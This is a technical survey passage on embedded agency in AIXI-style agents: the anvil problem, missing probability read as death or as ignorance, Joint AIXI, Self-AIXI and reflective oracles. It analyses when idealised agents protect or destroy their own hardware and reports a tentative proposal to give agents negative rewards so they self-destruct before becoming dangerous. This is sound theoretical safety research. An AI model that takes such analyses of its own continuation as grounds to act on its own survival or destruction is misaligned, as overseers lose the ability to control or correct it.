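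The difference can be a matter of degree. Suppose a lamp is lit with probability 0.9 if the robot's program outputs 1, and with probability 0.3 if it outputs 0. The two distributions share a probability of 0.3 for a lit lamp and 0.1 for a dark one, so they overlap by 0.4. The remaining 0.6 depends on the program, so the theory assigns a probability of at least 0.6 to the universe running it. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform does this for all programs at once.

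The agent still needs a link between physics and its percepts, but it gets the link from its own source code instead of adding a separate rule to each hypothesis. This makes the towel rule longer, because specifying when the constant changes now requires either describing the camera in physical terms or picking out the event of this agent's code receiving a black picture. Kosoy and Appel estimate that the second option adds about as many bits as the agent's code contains. If the code is 10,000 bits long, the weight of the rival hypothesis falls from $2^{-10}$ to about $2^{-10000}$. The weight would fall less for an agent with very short code.

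AIXI can't easily adopt this way of thinking as one more hypothesis, because it would need to specify its own source code. Kosoy says that code would be infinitely long because AIXI is incomputable. She thinks some other dualist agents might be able to adopt it if they had access to a computer that could run a short version of their code.

### Preferences about what exists

The original theory puts a strange restriction on what an agent can want. Under the theory, an agent can be certain that a program is running, but never that it isn't, because a more detailed description of the universe might reveal that it is. For example, Kosoy suggests that something smaller than quantum fields could encode suffering people. The agent plans for the worst case, so if it wanted a program not to run, it would have to assume that the program runs no matter what the agent does.

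The theory therefore requires that running more programs never makes an outcome worse. Suppose an agent cares only about the experiences of being in a red room and being in a green one. It must rank having neither as the worst outcome and having both as the best, even if it hates green rooms. More generally, no world can be worse than the destruction of everything. People have preferences that break this rule, and Kosoy called the rule the "weirdest and most controversial" part of the framework.

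*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Marcus Ogren, 2025) revises the bridge transform to remove the restriction, and credits Kosoy with the mathematics. The original transform keeps every possibility compatible with the agent's beliefs, including one in which every program runs. The revised version starts from the possibilities in which no more programs run than those beliefs require. The agent can then be confident that a program isn't running and want it to stay that way.

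Ogren illustrates a drawback of the revision with a universe that has only one possible physical state and a computation with two possible results. An agent with no information about the result concludes that the universe isn't doing the computation, because the physical state is the same whichever result is correct. An agent that is certain of the result must conclude that the universe is doing the computation, because the theory allows such certainty only if it is. Gaining information therefore introduces a possibility that the uninformed agent had ruled out, which never happens in the original version.

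Ogren thinks the biggest remaining gap is the lack of a theory of learning. Physicalist agents start by giving the rival hypotheses in the towel example much less weight, but nobody has yet proved a guarantee for these agents comparable to the error bound for Solomonoff's predictor.

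## The anvil and whether AIXI can expect its own destruction

Yudkowsky made a similar complaint before Kosoy, about the time after an agent's last percept rather than before its first. In a comment quoted by the forum entry *Anvil Problem*, he predicted that AIXI and AIXItl would sooner or later let an anvil fall on themselves "just to see what happens". His reason was that neither agent can conceive of an outside event changing its own computations. AIXItl is a computable version of AIXI that considers only programs up to length $l$ and runs each for at most $t$ steps per cycle.

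After the impact, the room still exists, with a crushed robot in it, but there may be no more percepts. An agent that predicts its percepts by simulating the room has to work out what "the anvil flattens the chip" implies for its own future percepts, and people disagree about whether AIXI can do that.

### One rule for every hypothesis

Bensinger developed the objection in two essays. The second, *The Problem with AIXI*, is a dialogue between "Rob", who speaks for Bensinger and Yudkowsky, and "Xia", a fictional defender of AIXI. Rob's main criticism is that AIXI has only one bridge rule: if the environment program prints $n$, AIXI senses $n$. Every hypothesis uses this rule, and no percept can change it, so AIXI can be uncertain about which program is printing but not about how the output relates to its experience.

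A physicalist robot could suspect that its sensation of a 4 is just a pattern of voltages in a chip, and conclude that without the chip it will sense nothing. AIXI has no hypothesis that equates a sensation with a physical state. Bensinger argues that AIXI may learn everything about the robot's hardware and still draw the wrong conclusion about what the anvil will do to its experiences.

Xia asks what AIXI would expect instead. Rob guesses that it would expect to keep perceiving the laboratory, or perhaps to see better once the broken lens was out of the way. He compares it to people who think that partial brain damage impairs the mind but complete destruction of the brain frees it.

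Xia proposes leaving the hypotheses alone and training AIXI with rewards, for example by lowering the reward a little whenever the robot starts to lift the anvil. Rob replies that this would teach AIXI what its programmers consider deadly, which may differ from what is deadly. AIXI may also notice that punishments come only when somebody's hand is near the button, and test what happens when nobody is there. And small punishments won't deter it from a cliff if it suspects a huge reward at the bottom. Keeping the robot away from all cliffs would work unless its job is to rescue climbers.

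These are good reasons to distrust the training, but they apply to many agents that learn from rewards. The objection specific to AIXI is about how much weight it gives to programs that stop.

### Whether a program that stops is always longer

Bensinger says that a standard Solomonoff inductor has no hypotheses in which the data end. That isn't true of $M$, which includes programs, such as the toy machine's program 11, that print the data so far and then nothing more. But Bensinger's second argument would apply even with these programs included.

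A program that reproduces all of AIXI's past percepts and then halts needs an instruction to halt, which has never helped it predict anything. Deleting that instruction makes the program shorter, and it still fits the past equally well. Rob therefore holds that the simplest program for any past will keep producing percepts. Xia suggests a special DEATH symbol that repeats forever once printed. Rob answers that a program that switches to DEATH is also longer than some program that prints more of the same.

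Xia then offers the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 and argues that a good predictor should take seriously the continuation 2, 0, 0, 0 and so on, an endless blank. Rob accepts the example but doubts that a robot's life just before a fatal fall will look like a countdown. In the robot's experience, every run of 0s has been followed by a 1, and every punishment has ended. Someone who keeps burning themselves while making toast one morning wouldn't conclude that the universe will cease to exist at the next attempt, and Rob thinks a Solomonoff inductor would see death in much the same way.

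The argument works when the halt is added to an already complete program. If specifying $N$ takes 30 bits, the program "run physics, read the camera and stop at step $N$" gets about a billionth of the weight of the same program without the stop.

But "always" is too strong. Which program is shortest depends on the machine. We could swap two of the toy machine's rules, so that the input 0 makes it print a single 0 and stop, while 11 makes it alternate for ever. After a first 0, the shortest program is then the one that stops. More importantly, a program may stop or go blank because of what it is already doing. The countdown reaches zero without being told when to. Similarly, a program that reads a simulated camera could run out of things to print when the camera is gone, and a program that carried on would then need the extra code.

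### The specialist's reply

Bensinger also posted comments by three unnamed AIXI specialists. One argued that AIXI doesn't need the idea of its percepts ending, because receiving nothing is effectively the same as receiving a black picture forever, with a fixed reward that is either neutral or the worst possible. AIXI considers every computable environment, including that one.

The specialist treats damage to the robot in the same way. Suppose that from cycle 718 onwards, choosing action $a_1$ has the effect $a_2$ used to have. AIXI will still take itself to have chosen $a_1$, but will see the right arm move instead of the left. To AIXI, this is just another environment. In the switch example, "the lamp copies the switch until cycle 718 and does the opposite afterwards" is also a program. It is longer than "the lamp copies the switch", but the shorter program is ruled out the first time it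 predicts the wrong percept. If the damage changes the actions or percepts in a way that no program can compute, neither AIXI nor any computable agent can learn the pattern.

The specialist concedes that AIXI can't fully understand its own workings and suspects that people can't either. As for the anvil, no learner knows that an action is dangerous until it has tried that action or a similar one. Parents deal with this by punishing children for small risks, and the specialist thinks programmers could do the same.

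This seems right about arms and cameras. Damage to the robot's memory is harder to account for, because the decision formula assumes that AIXI will choose its later actions well, using its whole history. An environment program could model the damage by replacing those choices with the muddled ones the damaged robot will make. AIXI would then expect its choices to stop having their usual effects, which is often reason enough to protect the memory chip, even if it never understands that the chip stores its memory.

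Improvements are harder to account for, because the formula already assumes perfect choices, so a faster chip seems to offer AIXI nothing. The specialist replies that a chip able to run AIXI needs no upgrade. That is true of the ideal agent, but any robot people could build would only approximate AIXI and might fail to recognize why better hardware would help.

*Anvil Problem* mentions an argument that a careful redefinition of AIXI could solve the problem in practice. The redefined agent works out what it would have chosen at each past step and compares that with what the robot visibly did. If engineers tamper harmlessly with the chip, the mismatches are evidence that physical events can override the agent's choices. The agent can then infer that an anvil would probably override them permanently.

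Defenders of AIXI also point out that people believed in immaterial souls for thousands of years and mostly avoided killing themselves by accident. But pain and a fear of heights protected those people whatever they believed. A designer could give a robot similar protection by connecting damage sensors to the reward. This would add to AIXI's percepts, but it wouldn't change AIXI's hypotheses about what follows the last percept.

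### What a crushed camera prints

Both sides' claims look different when applied to the physics-plus-location program. The program simulates the room, so it also simulates the anvil falling and the chip breaking. What it prints next depends on how its observer program extracts the robot's percepts. Here are three ways it could do so if the robot is standing still.

| Observer program | Before the impact | After the impact |
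|---|---|---|
| Read the voltages at the places where the chip's memory cells are | the camera's pictures | 0s for ever |
| Work out what light reaches the point where the lens is, and convert it into pixels | the same pictures | darkness until somebody moves the anvil, then pictures of the room |
| Find a working chip of this design in the robot, read one picture from it and repeat | the same pictures | nothing, because the search never ends |

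Every row has the same physics and the same percepts up to the impact, so those percepts can't change the relative weights of these programs. As with the counter, those weights depend on the universal machine.

This counts against Bensinger's claim that a program with a blank ending must always lose to a simpler rival. The voltage reader goes blank without any instruction about death. It may even be the shortest of the three, since the light reader has to specify how the chip turns light into bits, while the voltage reader gets that from the physics. But Bensinger is right that an accurate model of the anvil and the chip isn't enough, because the light reader has the same model and predicts that the pictures will come back.

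Minor damage would provide some evidence. If somebody disconnects one row of pixels, the voltage reader predicts a row of 0s and the light reader predicts a complete picture, so the next percept can refute the light reader. A power cut of an hour could distinguish the voltage reader from the searching program. The voltage reader predicts a stretch of 0s in the file for that hour, while the searching program predicts no gap, only a jump of an hour on the wall clock. Xia proposes a series of barely safe hardware modifications for a similar purpose.

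Such tests can't eliminate rules whose predictions differ only after the chip is completely lost, such as "read the voltages until they have all been 0 for a day, and then print bright pictures". As with the towel, these rules need extra bits, but nothing the robot has seen counts against them.

The robot could also watch an anvil crush another robot and see that robot's monitor go dark. Rob says people learn about their own deaths this way, because each of us thinks of ourselves as one mind among many. The evidence is less direct for AIXI, because all three programs in the table predict the dark monitor, which is a physical event in the room, and they differ only about AIXI's own stream. AIXI's observer program has to account for only one robot's percepts, so it gains no weight by also accounting for the other's. A physicalist might still prefer a single rule that says which physical processes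 have percepts and applies to both robots.

Whether AIXI drops the anvil then depends on the rewards it expects. Suppose it gets 0.4 a second and has 100 seconds left, so leaving the anvil alone is worth 40. If it drops the anvil, it might get nothing more, it might go on as before, or it might get the maximum of 1 a second, which would be worth 100. Let $p_0$ be the probability of getting nothing and $p_1$ the probability of getting the maximum. Dropping the anvil is the better choice only if

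$$60\,p_1 > 40\,p_0.$$

If the blank ending needs no extra bits and the promise of maximum reward needs 10, then $p_1$ is about a thousandth of $p_0$ and the robot leaves the anvil alone. If the blank ending needs 30 extra bits, as Bensinger's argument suggests, the robot drops it. Yudkowsky's prediction is therefore possible for some universal machines, but it doesn't follow from the definition of AIXI alone.

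### Missing probability as a chance of death

The searching program prints nothing after the impact, so its probability disappears from $M$'s forecasts, as the weight of the toy machine's program 11 did. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret such missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. If $h$ is the history so far and $a$ the next action, the semimeasure loss in environment $\nu$ is

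$$L_\nu(h,a) = 1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid h,a).$$

This is the probability that no percept follows. AIXI's policy needs a new percept before it can choose another action, so without one the interaction ends, which Martin and colleagues call death.

They use a version of AIXI that counts the reward of every cycle in which a percept arrives, even if the percepts stop before the end of the agent's lifetime. For this version they prove something close to the specialist's claim. Any environment with missing probability can be given a new percept, "dead", which has exactly that probability, brings a reward of 0 and repeats forever once it has appeared. This leaves every policy's expected reward unchanged, because the new terms in the sum are all multiplied by 0. An endless fixed percept is therefore equivalent to silence for this agent, provided that its reward is 0. The specialist allowed the reward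 to be either neutral or the worst possible, and those can be very different.

Suppose the robot knows that dropping the anvil will end its percepts. Leaving it alone is worth 40 and dropping it is worth 0, so the robot leaves it alone. If we subtract 1 from every reward, so that rewards range from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1, leaving the anvil alone is worth −60. Dropping it is still worth 0, so the robot drops it.

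In ordinary reinforcement learning, subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change which policy is best, because every policy loses the same amount. Here it can, because the end of the stream keeps its value of 0 while all other values fall. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent which knows its environment will avoid certain immediate death if rewards are never negative and some other action is worth more than 0. If all rewards are negative, it will choose certain death whenever it can. A robot with only negative rewards drops the anvil because it expects to die, whereas Yudkowsky's does so because it can't conceive of dying.

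Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest giving an agent negative rewards as a safety measure, so that it would have a reason to destroy itself once it was capable enough, before it could become dangerously intelligent. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous and that it would be difficult to give it a safe way to destroy itself.

AIXI doesn't know its environment, and surviving makes it overconfident about its safety. Suppose it gives equal weight to a risky environment, where every cycle has a 10% chance of being the last, and a safe one that is otherwise identical. At first it puts the chance of dying in the next cycle at 5%. If the risky environment is the real one, about 122 of every 1,000 such agents will survive 20 cycles. Each survivor will have multiplied the odds of the risky environment by $0.9^{20}$, or about 0.12, and will now put that chance at about 1.1%,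 although it is still 10%. Dying would have been evidence that the environment was risky, but the agents that died can't update on it.

Martin and colleagues prove that if AIXI keeps surviving in any computable risky environment, its estimate of its chance of dying tends to 0 along the actions it actually takes. The proof doesn't cover actions it avoids. They describe an agent that can either stay safely where it is or jump off a cliff. Because it never jumps, the environment where the fall is fatal and the one where it is harmless predict its percepts equally well, so their relative weights don't change. Similarly, if AIXI starts out believing that the anvil would kill it, a long life spent avoiding the anvil won't weaken that belief relative to an otherwise identical environment where the anvil is harmless.

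### Missing probability as ignorance

A program can stop producing output for reasons unrelated to destruction. For example, it might predict the lamp by searching for a number with a certain property, and search forever because no such number exists, even though the robot and the lamp are fine. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write that they know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match the chance of death. They propose that it could just as naturally mean that the agent has no idea what comes next.

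After a first 0, the toy machine assigns probability 9/14 to a 1 and leaves 4/14 unassigned. If the unassigned 4/14 represents ignorance, it could belong to either bit in any proportion, so the probability of a 1 is between 9/14 and 13/14. The agent's belief is then the set of all probability assignments that give every event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. Kosoy's infra-Bayesian beliefs are similar sets.

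Wyeth and Hutter study a cautious decision rule for an agent with such a belief. It judges each policy by the assignment in the set that gives that policy the lowest value. The rule uses the Choquet integral, a way of averaging that still works when probabilities don't add up to one. If 0 is the lowest possible reward, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever. That has the same value as death, so the cautious rule agrees with the usual definition of AIXI. In other cases the two interpretations can lead to opposite decisions.

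| Value of dropping an anvil that ends all forecasts | Rewards from 0 to 1 (leaving it alone is worth 40) | Rewards from −1 to 0 (leaving it alone is worth −60) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing probability is death | 0 | 0 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst | 0 | −100 |
| Ignorance, assuming the best | 100 | 0 |

The cautious robot leaves the anvil alone in both columns. Subtracting 1 from every reward also lowers the worst case by 1 per second, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. An optimistic robot drops the anvil in both columns.

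Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which the lowest reward is above 0. An agent can choose action 1, which pays 1, or action 2, which pays 2 but has a one in two chance of ending the interaction before it pays. Rewards count for half in the first cycle, a quarter in the second, and so on. If missing probability is death, always choosing 1 is worth 1 and always choosing 2 is worth only

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2\cdot\frac{1}{2^t}\cdot\frac{1}{2^t}=\frac23.$$

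Under the cautious rule, the worst that can follow a missing forecast is a reward of 1 forever, since the agent never gets less. This adds 2/3 to the value of always choosing 2, raising it to 4/3 and making that the better policy. Whether that is sensible depends on whether the agent is really in danger of being destroyed or merely has a model that sometimes fails to give a forecast, and the semimeasure is the same in both cases.

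In the same paper's framework, designers can replace the sum of rewards with a utility function, which assigns a value to each possible history of actions and percepts. On the death interpretation, they must also assign values to histories that end, so they can give death a value other than 0. An agent could then strongly prefer its percepts to continue. This preference would still be about the history, not the chip, and would lead the agent to protect the chip only if its leading programs predicted that percepts would end once the chip was destroyed.

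Wyeth and Hutter admit that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism, and suggest that a well-founded way of rescaling the probabilities, in the spirit of Solomonoff, might be a better solution. For the anvil, rescaling could bring back the problem Bensinger described. Suppose that just before the impact the searching program has 99% of the weight, the voltage reader 0.9% and the light reader 0.1%. The searching program then gives no forecast, so Solomonoff's rescaling excludes it and divides all the probability between the other two. The robot becomes certain that it will have more percepts, and assigns a 10% probability to seeing the room again when somebody lifts the anvil.

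## AIXI variants that predict the agent's own actions

None of AIXI's hypotheses explains why the robot reaches for the anvil, because every hypothesis takes the robot's actions as input. An obvious remedy is to include the actions in the string that the agent predicts. The hypotheses then cover the agent's choices, but it becomes harder to prove anything about the agent, and the agent may still not be a physicalist. Wyeth (2025) recalls in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* once believing that this simple change had solved the problem of dualism.

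### One string for actions and percepts

Joint AIXI, the agent that Wyeth and Hutter study, treats its history as a single string $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$ and applies Solomonoff's prior $M$ to all of it. If $h$ is the history so far and $a$ the next action, its forecast of the percept $e$ is

$$M(e\mid h\,a)=\sum_i w_i(h\,a)\,\nu_i(e\mid h\,a),\qquad w_i(h\,a)=\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h\,a)}{\sum_j w_j\,\nu_j(h\,a)}.$$

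In Joint AIXI, the weights $w_i(h\,a)$ depend on how well each hypothesis predicted both the actions and the percepts, whereas in AIXI they depend only on the percepts. Joint AIXI then plans ahead with the resulting forecasts, much as AIXI does with its own.

Suppose the robot has two hypotheses, one that the building's electricity has a fault and one that it doesn't. A fault would dim the lamp and disturb the robot's circuits, making the robot less likely to set its switch to 1. Under both hypotheses, the switch has no effect on the lamp.

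| | Supply sound | Supply faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Prior weight | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability that the robot chooses 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Probability that the lamp lights, whatever the robot does | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Weight after the robot chooses 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Weight after the robot chooses 0 | 1/8 | 7/8 |

Joint AIXI gives the lamp a 65% chance of lighting if it chooses 1 and a 27.5% chance if it chooses 0, so it chooses 1 if light brings reward. AIXI would put the chance at 50% either way. Wyeth and Hutter describe joint AIXI's reasoning as a kind of evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news. But choosing 1 may not be evidence that the supply is sound, because a robot that chooses 1 to get good news will do so whether or not it is. Hypotheses that predict this will gradually gain weight.

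Putting actions in the string also gives the agent a reason to model its own hardware. Joint AIXI, unlike AIXI, gives a program more weight for predicting the robot's actions, which the program can do by simulating the robot's chip. If the simulation adds 5,000 bits to the program and saves one bit per action, the savings offset the added length after 5,000 actions. The simulation would also explain a coincidence that troubled Rischel: the world contains a brain whose output matches the agent's choices. They match because the simulated chip now produces those choices.

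The hypotheses are still about a string, however, and the mixture still merges those that give every string the same probability. This includes some hypotheses that AIXI's mixture keeps separate. For example, if the robot always chooses 1, a lamp that copies the switch and a lamp that is always on lead to the same string probabilities, so the two hypotheses merge. Joint AIXI can still forecast what would follow a 0, but only from other entries, in which the robot sometimes chooses 0.

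### How the prior can fail to learn copying

Solomonoff's convergence theorem requires a computable source for the whole string. Joint AIXI is not computable, so its actions may break that condition even if the lamp and the room are computable. Wyeth and Hutter could find no useful guarantee about the actions, so they considered the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them.

The test case is the copying environment, where each percept repeats the action before it, so a history might begin 00 11 11 00. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, remark that any child would quickly learn such a pattern, but they prove that for some choices of the first bit in each pair, the probability $M$ assigns to the correct second bit does not converge to one.

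The proof begins by constructing a string $z$ that $M$ gives almost no chance of continuing. Choose a number $n$, start with the empty string, and approximate $M$ from below. Whenever the approximation shows that adding one of the two bits would give a string with probability above $2^{-n}$, add the other bit instead. Each step gives up more than $2^{-n}$ of probability, so the process must stop within $2^n$ steps. Neither continuation of the final string $z$ then has a probability above $2^{-n}$. But $z$ itself is fairly probable, since a short program containing $n$ can follow the same procedure, print $z$ as it grows and then print nothing more. If $K(n)$ is the length of the shortest program for $n$,

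$$M(0\mid z)+M(1\mid z)\;\le\; c\cdot 2^{\,1-n+K(n)}.$$

For $n=100$, $K(n)$ is at most about 14 bits, plus a constant, so the bound is roughly $2^{-85}$ times a constant. Lattimore and colleagues join many such strings, with $n$ growing fast enough to outweigh everything before it, and then double every bit. At infinitely many pairs in the doubled string, $M$ assigns a substantial probability to the string ending after the pair's first bit.

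The probability $M$ assigns to the wrong bit tends to zero, and the probability it assigns to the correct, copied bit stays above a fixed positive number, so a robot that bets on the likelier bit will eventually win every time. But the two probabilities repeatedly sum to less than one. If the shortfall is interpreted as the probability of death, the robot will repeatedly overestimate its chance of dying in an environment that poses no danger.

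If these lapses lowered joint AIXI's forecast for the correct percept to 0.9 on a hundred occasions, those occasions alone would bring the product of its forecasts below 0.00003. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some action sequences this product falls to zero. AIXI's product, by dominance, can never fall below the weight of the copying environment. The joint prior therefore doesn't dominate AIXI's prior, and AIXI's guarantee of limited regret doesn't carry over to joint AIXI.

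It is unclear how general the failure is. Lattimore and colleagues state that their results hold for every universal machine. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, define the universal prior differently and think the failure occurs for some universal priors but not all.

More importantly, nobody has shown that joint AIXI would choose the actions that cause the failure. Those actions must form an incomputable sequence. In Wyeth and Hutter's copying environment, the percept is also the reward, so an agent that had learned the rule would choose 1 every time. The history would then be all 1s, which $M$ learns quickly. To cause the failure, the agent would have to keep giving up reward in an incomputable pattern. Wyeth and Hutter took up the subject because Wyeth had found no solid proof that AIXI can't work as an embedded agent, meaning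 one that is part of the world it acts in. Their theorem shows a weakness in the joint prior, but it isn't such a proof.

### Normalising the prior

The failure comes from missing probability, so Solomonoff's rescaling is a natural remedy. Lattimore and colleagues prove that the rescaled prior eventually predicts every bit that a computable rule determines, even if an adversary chooses all the others. Wyeth and Hutter apply this result to joint AIXI. In any deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, the rescaled probability that joint AIXI assigns to the correct percept tends to one, whatever the actions are.

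To see why, let $x$ be the true string up to some copied bit, and let $x'$ be the same string with that bit wrong. Any program that prints $x'$ has just broken the rule for the first time. A computer can detect this and cut off the output there, so these programs can be treated as if they printed $x'$ and halted. Their total weight is at most a constant times $m(x')$, the probability that a random program which marks its own end prints exactly $x'$ and halts. Flipping one bit takes only a fixed amount of extra code, so $m(x')$ is at most a constant times $m(x)$, and

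$$M_{\text{norm}}(\text{wrong bit})\;\le\;\frac{M(x')}{M(x)}\;\le\;c\,\frac{m(x)}{M(x)}\;\to\;0.$$

The ratio tends to zero because $M(x)$ also counts the programs that go on printing after $x$. The last step relies on a theorem that four other mathematicians communicated privately, and it gives no rate of convergence. Bauwens and Kuznetsov could find no public proof of the theorem, and in November 2026 they published a different argument that gives rates.

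If $\varepsilon_n$ is the rescaled probability of the wrong bit at the $n$th copied position, they prove that the sum of $\varepsilon_n^\gamma$ is finite for every $\gamma>1$, but that the sum of $\varepsilon_n$ itself can be infinite. Errors of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on would behave like this. Their squares add up to less than 0.65, while the errors themselves add up without limit. The probability of getting through to the error of $1/N$ without a surprise is

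$$\Bigl(1-\tfrac12\Bigr)\Bigl(1-\tfrac13\Bigr)\cdots\Bigl(1-\tfrac1N\Bigr)=\frac1N,$$

which tends to zero. The robot could thus be almost sure that the next percept will follow the rule and equally sure that some later one won't. Bauwens and Kuznetsov illustrate this with a person who receives extra information every day from an unexplained black box. That person might come to expect that the sun will one day fail to rise, while worrying less and less about tomorrow.

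The sequences that produce this effect are incomputable, and any computable random source generates one with probability zero. A robot that chose its actions by tossing coins would therefore almost surely avoid the effect. This reasoning doesn't rule out the effect for joint AIXI, whose actions are not computable.

AIXI's way of handling actions gives a better guarantee on total error than the rescaled joint prior. For a rule with a $k$-bit program, Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that the total error of a prior like AIXI's is at most $k\ln 2$ (about 693 when $k$ is 1,000) plus a constant. For the rescaled joint prior, the total can be infinite, and even their general bound on the sum of higher powers of the errors grows exponentially with $k$.

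None of these results covers a random environment, such as a lamp that lights 80% of the time when the switch is at 1. Lattimore and colleagues listed that case as an open problem in 2011. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the positive result extends to it, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov deal only with rules that fix a bit completely, so the question still seems open.

### Agents that belong to their own hypothesis class

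Joint AIXI runs into difficulties because it is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses. Reflective AIXI removes this gap by giving the agent and its hypotheses access to the same reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what machines using that oracle will do. A machine could ask the oracle whether it is itself more than 50% likely to print a 1, then do the opposite of the answer. The oracle avoids contradiction by answering yes or no at random with equal probability. The machine then prints a 1 exactly half the time, which is the borderline case where random answers are allowed. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses such oracles to define a class of environments, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) proves that this class includes environments containing other Bayesian agents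 "of equal power". A reflective AIXI agent therefore has a "grain of truth", meaning that its prior gives the true environment some weight even when that environment contains other agents of its kind. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, so a program can approximate them. Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent approach to embeddedness, though they note that the agent still has unlimited computing power. But in its original form, reflective AIXI takes its own actions as input, so it can model another agent of its kind more fully than it models itself.

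Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, predicts its own actions. It keeps one mixture over environments, which it updates on percepts, and another over policies, which it updates on actions. For each possible next action, it estimates the reward that would follow if its predicted policy chose all later actions. Catt and colleagues tried to prove that Self-AIXI eventually behaves like AIXI, but they assumed that its policy class could contain its own policy and gave no example of such a class. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues use reflective oracles to provide one in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). In the example of the electricity supply, Self-AIXI would treat its choice of 0 as evidence about its policy but not about the lamp.

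The proof also needed a technical condition, which Wyeth says essentially assumes the conclusion. Wyeth's example is an agent on an island that could swim to a better one but might choose to sink once in the water. Suppose the better island is worth 100, staying is worth 60 and drowning is worth 0. If the agent gives itself only a 50% chance of choosing to swim, jumping is worth 50, so it stays and never finds out that it would have swum. AIXI would jump, because it plans its later actions instead of predicting them. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) avoids the condition by having Self-AIXI occasionally act at random, and proves that this version eventually comes within a small margin of the best performance.

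An agent can also benefit from distrusting itself. In another of Wyeth's examples, radiation in some rooms of a nuclear site flips bits in a cleanup robot's memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI might keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn that it behaves badly there.

Meulemans and colleagues have the agent predict its actions and percepts jointly, using a class of hypotheses that includes the agent itself. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that generates both the actions and the percepts. They prove that if the agent's prior gives weight to the true universe, including the agent, its forecasts of its actions and percepts converge to the true probabilities. They construct suitable classes with reflective oracles and with a new device, the reflective universal inductor, which they prove exists. It answers queries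 about the forecasts of a mixture whose members can themselves query the device. This inductor is closer to Solomonoff's method than reflective oracles are, because it doesn't redistribute the probability of programs that stop producing output. However, it requires all agents to share one prior and limits how far ahead they can plan.

The prior over universes also gives more weight to worlds in which other agents resemble this one. If the robot's code takes 10,000 bits, describing a universe with two copies of the robot requires those bits only once, while describing one with two unrelated robots of the same complexity requires 20,000 bits for their code. This matters in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect,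 while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. If the robot assigns probability $p$ to the other player making the same choice as it does, its expected score is $3p$ for cooperating and $5-4p$ for defecting, so it cooperates when $p$ is above 5/7.

With a reflective oracle, the choice between joint and separate prediction affects forecasts much less than it does for ordinary AIXI. Let $\psi\zeta$ be the product of Self-AIXI's environment and policy forecasts, and $\xi$ the joint prior. The machine that computes $\psi\zeta$ is one of the hypotheses in $\xi$, so $\xi$ is at least a constant times $\psi\zeta$. The action and percept forecasts of $\xi$ also belong to Self-AIXI's two classes, so the reverse inequality holds too. Wyeth concludes that $\psi\zeta$ and $\xi$ agree up to a constant factor and differ only in their initial bias. Self-AIXI can approximately learn that its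 choices and its surroundings have a common cause, and the joint agent can learn that they don't. The relationship is similar to that between $M$ and Hutter's pairs of programs.

### An agent made of bits on a tape

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) goes much further by making the agent part of the environment. In an intermediate version, the environment can rewrite the agent's code and memory, but an outside device still runs the code. In the final version, the environment runs the code itself. The agent is a set of bits on one tape of the environment's machine, and it gets only as much computing time as the environment provides. Orseau and Ring describe this as closer to physicalism than to dualism.

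Let $\pi_t$ be the contents of the agent's tape at time $t$, $u$ the utility of a history of such contents, $\gamma_t$ the importance of time $t$, and $\rho$ a model of the environment. The value of a history is

$$V(\pi_1\ldots\pi_{t-1})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_1\ldots\pi_{t-1})\Bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_1\ldots\pi_t)+V(\pi_1\ldots\pi_t)\Bigr],$$

and the best agent is the initial string $\pi_1$, up to some maximum length, with the highest value. AIXI's formula alternates between averaging over percepts and choosing the best action. Here there is only one choice, at the beginning, and everything afterwards is the environment's computation. Orseau and Ring accept that, in this sense, only whoever writes the initial program makes a genuine choice.

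Their example is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Part of the agent's initial pattern is its "heart", and the utility is 1 while the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders may destroy the heart, so a good initial pattern has to avoid them. The utility depends on the heart itself and not on a percept of it, so if an anvil crushed the heart, the utility would be 0 regardless of the output of a crushed camera. The utility could equally count all the live cells in the grid, since after the first step $\pi_t$ is just the part of the environment that the utility function depends on.

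That removes the boundary between agent and world, but it also removes the agent's hypotheses from the theory. The model $\rho$ expresses the designers' beliefs about the environment. The winning bits might contain a physicalist reasoner, a copy of some dualist program or a fixed set of reflexes, but the formula requires none of these. Wyeth and Hutter grant that the proposal seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt that it assumes enough to be a useful theory of intelligence. Their doubt seems justified if the goal is to learn how an embedded agent should reason, although the formula clearly defines what the agent's designers would be looking for.

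### Losing the boundary without gaining a world

| | Does it predict its own actions? | Can its hypotheses include agents like itself? | What receives a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | no | no | percepts, given actions |
| Joint AIXI | yes | no | one string of actions and percepts |
| Reflective AIXI | no | yes | percepts, given actions |
| Self-AIXI with a reflective oracle | yes | yes | actions and percepts, in separate mixtures |
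| Meulemans and colleagues' agents | yes | yes | one string of actions and percepts |
| Orseau and Ring's agents | not necessarily | depends on the program | contents of the agent's tape, in the designers' model |

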